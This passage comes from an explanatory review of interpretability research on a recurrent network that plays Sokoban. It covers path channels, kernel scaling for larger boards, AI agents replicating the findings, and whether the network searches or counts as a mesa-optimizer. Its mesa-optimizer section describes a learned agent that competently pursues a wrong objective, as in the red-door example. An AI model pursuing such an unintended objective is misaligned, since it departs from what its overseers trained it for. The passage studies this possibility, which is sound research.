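This result is expected if the network starts its box routes at boxes and targets, as FAR.AI's network does. It also shows that these routes depend little on whether they are feasible.

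On some of these boards, the whole plan disappeared again after many moves. The researchers call this an unexplained curiosity. The cause may be the same drift that could explain why FAR.AI's agent performs worse with too many thinking steps.

Five other examples used boards with five or six boxes and as many targets, instead of four of each. The decoded plans again connected boxes to targets within the first few moves. This helps explain why the DRC agent tested by Guez and colleagues performed almost as well with seven boxes as with four. The same kernels apply to every square, so an extra box needs no extra weights. However, the researchers designed and selected the boards in these examples, and did not report how often the routes were correct.

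### Larger boards

A DRC agent's output network accepts only one board size, so the agent can't be tested on a larger board without modification. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced this network, which has about 0.8 million parameters, with a 135-parameter logistic regression that reads the next move from the top layer's hidden state. Such a small replacement can work because the layers before it have already copied the next move to the pooled channels.

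The replacement chooses the same move as the original output network 77.9% of the time. A different move need not be a mistake, and the agent can usually undo a wrong step if it isn't pushing a box, though one bad push can make a level unsolvable. With the replacement, the agent solved boards with two to three times the area of its training boards, including a 13x17 level from XSokoban, a collection of puzzles for human players.

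The network also fails on some large boards that look simple. The researchers built a zig-zag level that they could enlarge by adding and lengthening alleys. The agent solved it at widths up to 15 squares and failed at every larger width. It solved the backtrack level, in which a route has to retreat from a wall, at 20x20 but not at 30x30 or 40x40.

The path channels show why. On the 40x40 board, activation gets weaker as a route gets longer, and the route can't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Training on 10x10 boards gave the kernels no reason to be strong enough for longer distances. A simple model of this assumes that each extension multiplies the activation by a constant $\rho$. If the researchers multiply the kernels by $s$, the activation after $n$ squares is

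$$a_n = (s\rho)^n a_0 .$$

With an illustrative $\rho$ of 0.8, only 11% of the starting activation remains after ten squares. Setting $s$ to 1.2 raises the factor to 0.96 and leaves 66%. Setting it to 1.4 raises the factor to 1.12, so the signal would grow at every square until it reached the gates' limits. The actual gates are nonlinear and combine many channels, but a route still fades when the kernels are too weak, and kernels that are too strong amplify everything, including mistakes.

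Taufeeque and colleagues scaled the kernels that update each layer's cell state from its earlier state and from the layer below. Scaling them by 1.2 let the agent solve zig-zag levels up to 25 squares wide. The route through a board that wide is nearly three times as long as the route through one 15 squares wide, because the alleys are both longer and more numerous.

The paper gives conflicting factors for solving the 40x40 backtrack level, 1.4 in the main text and 1.2 in the appendix. The figure of 1.2 is more likely to be right, because the appendix uses this level at 1.4 as its example of a route that gets stuck in a loop. On much larger boards, routes fade even with the stronger kernels.

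The researchers chose this change because of what they had learned about the kernels, and its success supports their explanation. But the main text describes the change as strengthening the path extension kernels, whereas the scaled kernels also connect many other channels. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels gave worse results, so long routes evidently need more than stronger extension. The signals that stop routes, or those that pass between path channels and the rest of the network, may have to grow in proportion.

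### AI research agents given the same question

In October 2026, Du and Chung set six AI research agents to work on a trained Sokoban agent. This tests whether other investigators would reach the same conclusions as Bush and colleagues. The research agents were built on three different language models and worked without internet access in Station, a simulated research community where agents run experiments, write papers and read each other's work.

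Their average of 75.8% of the paper's 11 findings hides large differences between kinds of finding.

| Kind of finding | Number of findings | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 4 | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% |
| Editing the plan | 3 | 60.5% |

The agents recovered three of the four findings about how plans form, namely gradual refinement, revision of bad routes and parallel growth, about 85% of the time. They never recovered the fourth, that routes grow from both boxes and targets, which lowered the share for the group. Two other automated research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of all 11 findings, mostly the probing ones. Du and Chung attribute these low rates partly to unsuitable probe labels chosen early on. The choice of label, which Bush and colleagues made by reasoning about the game, thus seems to matter a good deal for the rest of the analysis.

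A language model graded the reports. One author of the Sokoban paper also graded six of them without knowing which system had written each, and agreed with the model's grades on 64 of 66 judgments. The study is not fully independent, because the two papers share an author and the list of findings comes from the earlier one. It also reanalyses a trained agent supplied to the AI researchers, so it doesn't show that other Sokoban agents would develop the same plans.

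The AI agents may have known some of the answers. Their language models' training data ends between January 2025 and January 2026, and the Sokoban paper appeared at a conference in April 2025. Du and Chung say they cannot rule out that the models had seen it. They point out that the other systems and direct questioning recovered few of the findings, and that the grading required experimental evidence as well as a correct claim. The results also count somewhat against simple recall, because the paper's abstract describes the Sokoban agent's method as resembling bidirectional search, and a team working from memory would probably have looked for routes growing from both ends.

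## Whether the process is search, and whether it has an objective

Bush and colleagues conclude that their agent learned something close to bidirectional search. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and describe FAR.AI's network as a learned optimizer with its own objective. Both claims depend on how search is defined.

### The four parts of a search algorithm

In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as considering many plans and picking the best one by some criterion. An appendix to the path-channel paper by Taufeeque and colleagues lists four parts that a search algorithm needs:

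1. a representation of states;
2. a transition model, which gives the states that can follow from each action;
3. a heuristic for deciding which states to expand next;
4. a value function for choosing a plan when the search ends.

In A\*, these parts are easy to point to. Its states in Sokoban are whole boards, and it always expands the board $n$ with the lowest

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves made so far and $h(n)$ estimates how many are still needed. It chooses between complete solutions by their actual length. The table sets this beside what researchers have found in FAR.AI's network.

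| Part | A\* | Closest counterpart in the network | Missing or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | whole boards | squares marked with directions | a record of the agent and all boxes at one future moment |
| Transition model | the rules of the game | extension kernels and stopping signals | the agent's access to a box, and later positions of other boxes |
| What to expand | lowest $f(n)$ | all routes at once, more strongly straight ahead than around corners | what draws routes towards boxes and targets |
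| Value for choosing | length of the solution | strength of activation | a score for a whole plan |

The first row matters most. Someone reading the path channels can follow a box's route and work out where it will be after five pushes, but not where the other three boxes will be then. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the network has no unified representation of the state.

This also limits the transition model. If the agent is at $p$ and the boxes are at $b_1$ to $b_4$, pushing the first box in direction $d$ changes the board as follows:

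$$(p,\, b_1,\, b_2,\, b_3,\, b_4) \;\to\; (b_1,\; b_1 + d,\; b_2,\, b_3,\, b_4).$$

The push is legal only if $p = b_1 - d$ and the square $b_1 + d$ contains no wall or other box. The extension kernels capture the change from $b_1$ to $b_1 + d$, and the stopping signals rule out pushes into walls. The known mechanisms don't check the condition on $p$ or track where the other boxes will have moved by then. No experiment has shown either group's network simulating a whole future board.

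The network deletes each finished move from its plan, which Taufeeque and colleagues cite as further evidence of a transition model. But the new picture of the board triggers the deletion, so the deletion shows that the network keeps its plan up to date, not that it predicts what a move will do.

The rule for what to expand looks more like ordinary search. On the backtrack level, the route growing backward from the target initially went straight at its first decision point. It turned there only after negative activation from a wall had weakened the straight branch. A depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then returns to an earlier choice, could have visited the squares in a similar order. But a depth-first search would also keep a list of untried choices, whereas the network's only known record of them is the activation itself.

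### Path activations as values

In reinforcement learning, a value function $Q(s,a)$ predicts the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. Path channels similarly hold a number for each direction on each square, and Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these numbers also play a similar role. Targets contribute positive activation and walls contribute negative activation. The kernels spread both along the route, and the winner-takes-all mechanism keeps the direction with the strongest activation.

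The researchers call this an analogue of a value function, and their slides say "sort of a value function".

The hedge is fair, because an activation isn't a prediction of reward. The network also doesn't store the value of a plan as a single number, since a route's strength is spread over many squares whose activations keep changing in response to one another.

The clearest difference from a true value function concerns length. Consider a route of $n$ pushes that ends with a box on a target, and suppose that every push takes one move. With FAR.AI's penalty of 0.1 per move, the reward of 1 for the target and the discount of 0.97, the route is worth

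$$V(n) = 0.97^{\,n-1} - 0.1 \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 0.97^{k}.$$

This gives about 0.19 for a route of 7 pushes and −0.40 for one of 13, excluding later rewards, which the longer route would also delay. A value function that matched the training reward would therefore rate the shorter route about 0.6 points higher. But in the experiment with two unfinished routes, the network kept the 13-square route when both were equally close to completion.

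On boards of ordinary size, the values in the path channels don't capture plan length. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they don't capture it at all, which is slightly too strong because activation fades along very long routes on large boards.

The critic's value estimate depends on route length, but the output network computes it after the last tick and doesn't feed it back into the recurrent layers, so the estimate can't select the route.

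The claim that the network picks the route with the highest value also risks being circular. If "value" just means activation strength, the claim is true by definition. It is informative only if strength depends on something that makes a route good. The experiments with walls provide some evidence of this, since a route loses strength when it runs into an obstacle. Nobody has shown that strength also tracks how much reward a route will bring.

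### The case that the network evaluates its plans

Bush and colleagues address the question with three conditions for planning. Their probes support the first, that the agent forms plans, and their edits support the third, that plans influence its actions. The evidence is weakest for the second, that the agent evaluates plans by predicting their consequences.

They base their argument for search on the standard idea in AI that planning, in a game with fixed rules and full information, amounts to searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They suggest that the agent's goal in this search is to find feasible routes from boxes to targets. This would explain why routes still form on boards with no agent or with extra boxes. They also suggest that the agent's map of future pushes serves as an implicit world model, because it represents both the actions and their effects on the boxes.

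A map of where boxes will go predicts consequences, but to evaluate plans, the network must also use that prediction to prefer one plan over another. The evidence that it does so is a set of pictures, all from handmade levels, in which a better route replaces a bad one. Bush and colleagues call these pictures "suggestive" and rely on their edits for what they consider more conclusive evidence. But most of those edits test the third condition, whether a plan controls behaviour, and an agent could follow an edited plan without having evaluated it.

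The edits in the corridor levels come closest to filling this gap. Changing the agent's later path in those levels also changed how it pushed the nearby box, as one would expect if the network had detected a conflict between the two. A more direct test would be to train a probe to distinguish feasible routes from infeasible ones while both are still active, then edit that signal and see whether the network keeps an infeasible route. No published probe has been trained to make this distinction.

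FAR.AI's tests of negative activation on 512 levels give firmer evidence of a narrow kind of evaluation, but they don't show the network predicting that a push will cut off another box.

### Settling on a route without searching

The results have another possible reading, in which the network never compares plans as wholes. Each square adjusts its activations to those of its neighbours and to the board, and the process repeats until the directions fit together. If $a$ stands for all the path activations and $x$ for the picture, each update has the form

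$$a^{\text{new}} = F(a^{\text{old}}, x),$$

and a finished plan is a pattern that $F$ leaves almost unchanged. On this reading, the network settles into a solution much as a stretched net settles into a shape, and a rejected route is just an unstable pattern.

This explains much of the evidence. Routes would grow from both ends and in parallel, and extra ticks would improve them. A route that had already settled could persist after a better one opened, and a longer route could beat a shorter one if it connected more strongly. Successful edits are also consistent with this explanation, because the settled pattern would still control the agent's moves.

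FAR.AI's earlier maze network shows that such a process can find paths. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports comparable planning-like behaviour in model-free recurrent agents, in an environment with resource patches and predators. The paper attributes this behaviour to the agents' emergent dynamics and notes that they had no explicit memory module or world model.

Results that involve more than one route are harder to explain with local signals. The known kernels don't show how such signals would steer one box away from a target that another box needs, or remove a route because the agent can't get behind the box. The corridor levels are less of a problem because the agent's path and the unwanted push meet on the same target square.

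Local spreading and search are not necessarily alternatives, however. Value iteration, a textbook planning method, also works by repeated local updates. For an agent walking on a grid, it computes

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the square that action $a$ leads to, $r$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ is the discount. Each square needs information only from its neighbours, yet the values settle at the best total reward available from each square. What makes this planning is that the settled numbers have a known meaning and the best action follows from them. The path activations have no such established meaning. They reliably mark routes, but nobody has shown what quantity, if any, they settle on.

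### The mesa-optimizer claim

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible network weights. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective of its search is its mesa-objective.

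The definition concerns how a system works internally, so a system doesn't qualify just by producing good results. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle doesn't qualify, because the search for a good design was done by the person who made it. Hubinger also called the definition very mechanistic on the podcast AXRP (2021), and said that optimization is notoriously hard to define.

The distinction matters because training doesn't set the mesa-objective directly. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things. Both objectives earn full reward in training, but they lead to different behaviour once the doors are blue and other objects are red.

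Taufeeque and colleagues claim that FAR.AI's network shows that agents of this kind exist. They mention an earlier argument that transformers perform linear regression on their input and so optimize a regression loss, but they consider that hardly agentic. For their own network, they cite the planning process and the path activations, which they interpret as a learned value function. They add that this value function differs harmlessly from the training reward because it omits the penalty of 0.1 per move.

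Whether the claim is right depends largely on what "explicitly represented" means. Parts of an objective are visible in the network's activations, where entity channels mark the targets and path activations combine signals about targets and obstacles. But according to the researchers, the preference for short routes exists only in the kernels that extend routes. The preference for connected routes also seems to come from the kernels and the competition between directions. Both preferences are implicit in how activation spreads, and no known part of the network represents them separately.

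MuZero predicts rewards and values as separate outputs, which its tree search uses. Replacing those predictions could make the same search pursue a different goal. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, the same activations hold both the route and its supposed value. Marking a different square as a target might redirect a route, but no known edit would make the network prefer, say, long routes to short ones.

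The definition can also be read more loosely. Hubinger and colleagues treat human brains as mesa-optimizers produced by evolution, though nobody can point to a separate objective function in a brain. If humans qualify, the definition can't require an objective that researchers can isolate and replace. It would then be reasonable to call FAR.AI's network a mesa-optimizer, provided that competition between partial routes counts as search.

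Very simple systems also qualify under the looser reading. The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls its maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because the network can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to help much in studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban network handles several boxes and competing routes, but its goals are still all of one type.

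The supposed mismatch with the training reward also needs qualifying. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which a system's actions appear to serve. FAR.AI's agent normally takes short routes, so its behaviour fits the penalty even if its path activations do not reflect it. The researchers exposed the difference only by planting two unfinished routes in the network's state. This mismatch is much weaker than the one in the red-door example, in which the agent competently pursues the wrong thing. The Sokoban agent's known failures on large boards are a separate problem, because there the routes fade before they connect.

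Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Knowing whether the network searches would therefore not settle whether it has one, and calling it an optimizer would not show what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

### Behaviour that the known mechanisms do not explain

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering, and the gaps they list bear on whether the network searches. One gap is how the network switches between boxes. Some Sokoban levels can be solved only if the boxes are pushed in the right order, because one box may have to move out of the way of the next. A search over whole boards would find a workable order as part of its solution. A separate route for each box doesn't specify an order, so either another mechanism supplies it or it emerges move by move.

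Another unexplained result is that small changes to a level can switch the network to a plan that is no better. A search that scores plans consistently should change its choice only when the scores change or are nearly tied. A process that settles into a pattern could easily end in a different one after a small disturbance. This sensitivity is therefore some evidence for settling, although an ordinary search with a poor heuristic could also be erratic.

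The 21 unlabelled channels might contain the missing checks on whole plans, such as whether a push will cut off another box, which would strengthen the case for search. They might instead contain separate rules for common traps, which would weaken it. Both possibilities are consistent with the network's apparent use of these channels on harder levels.
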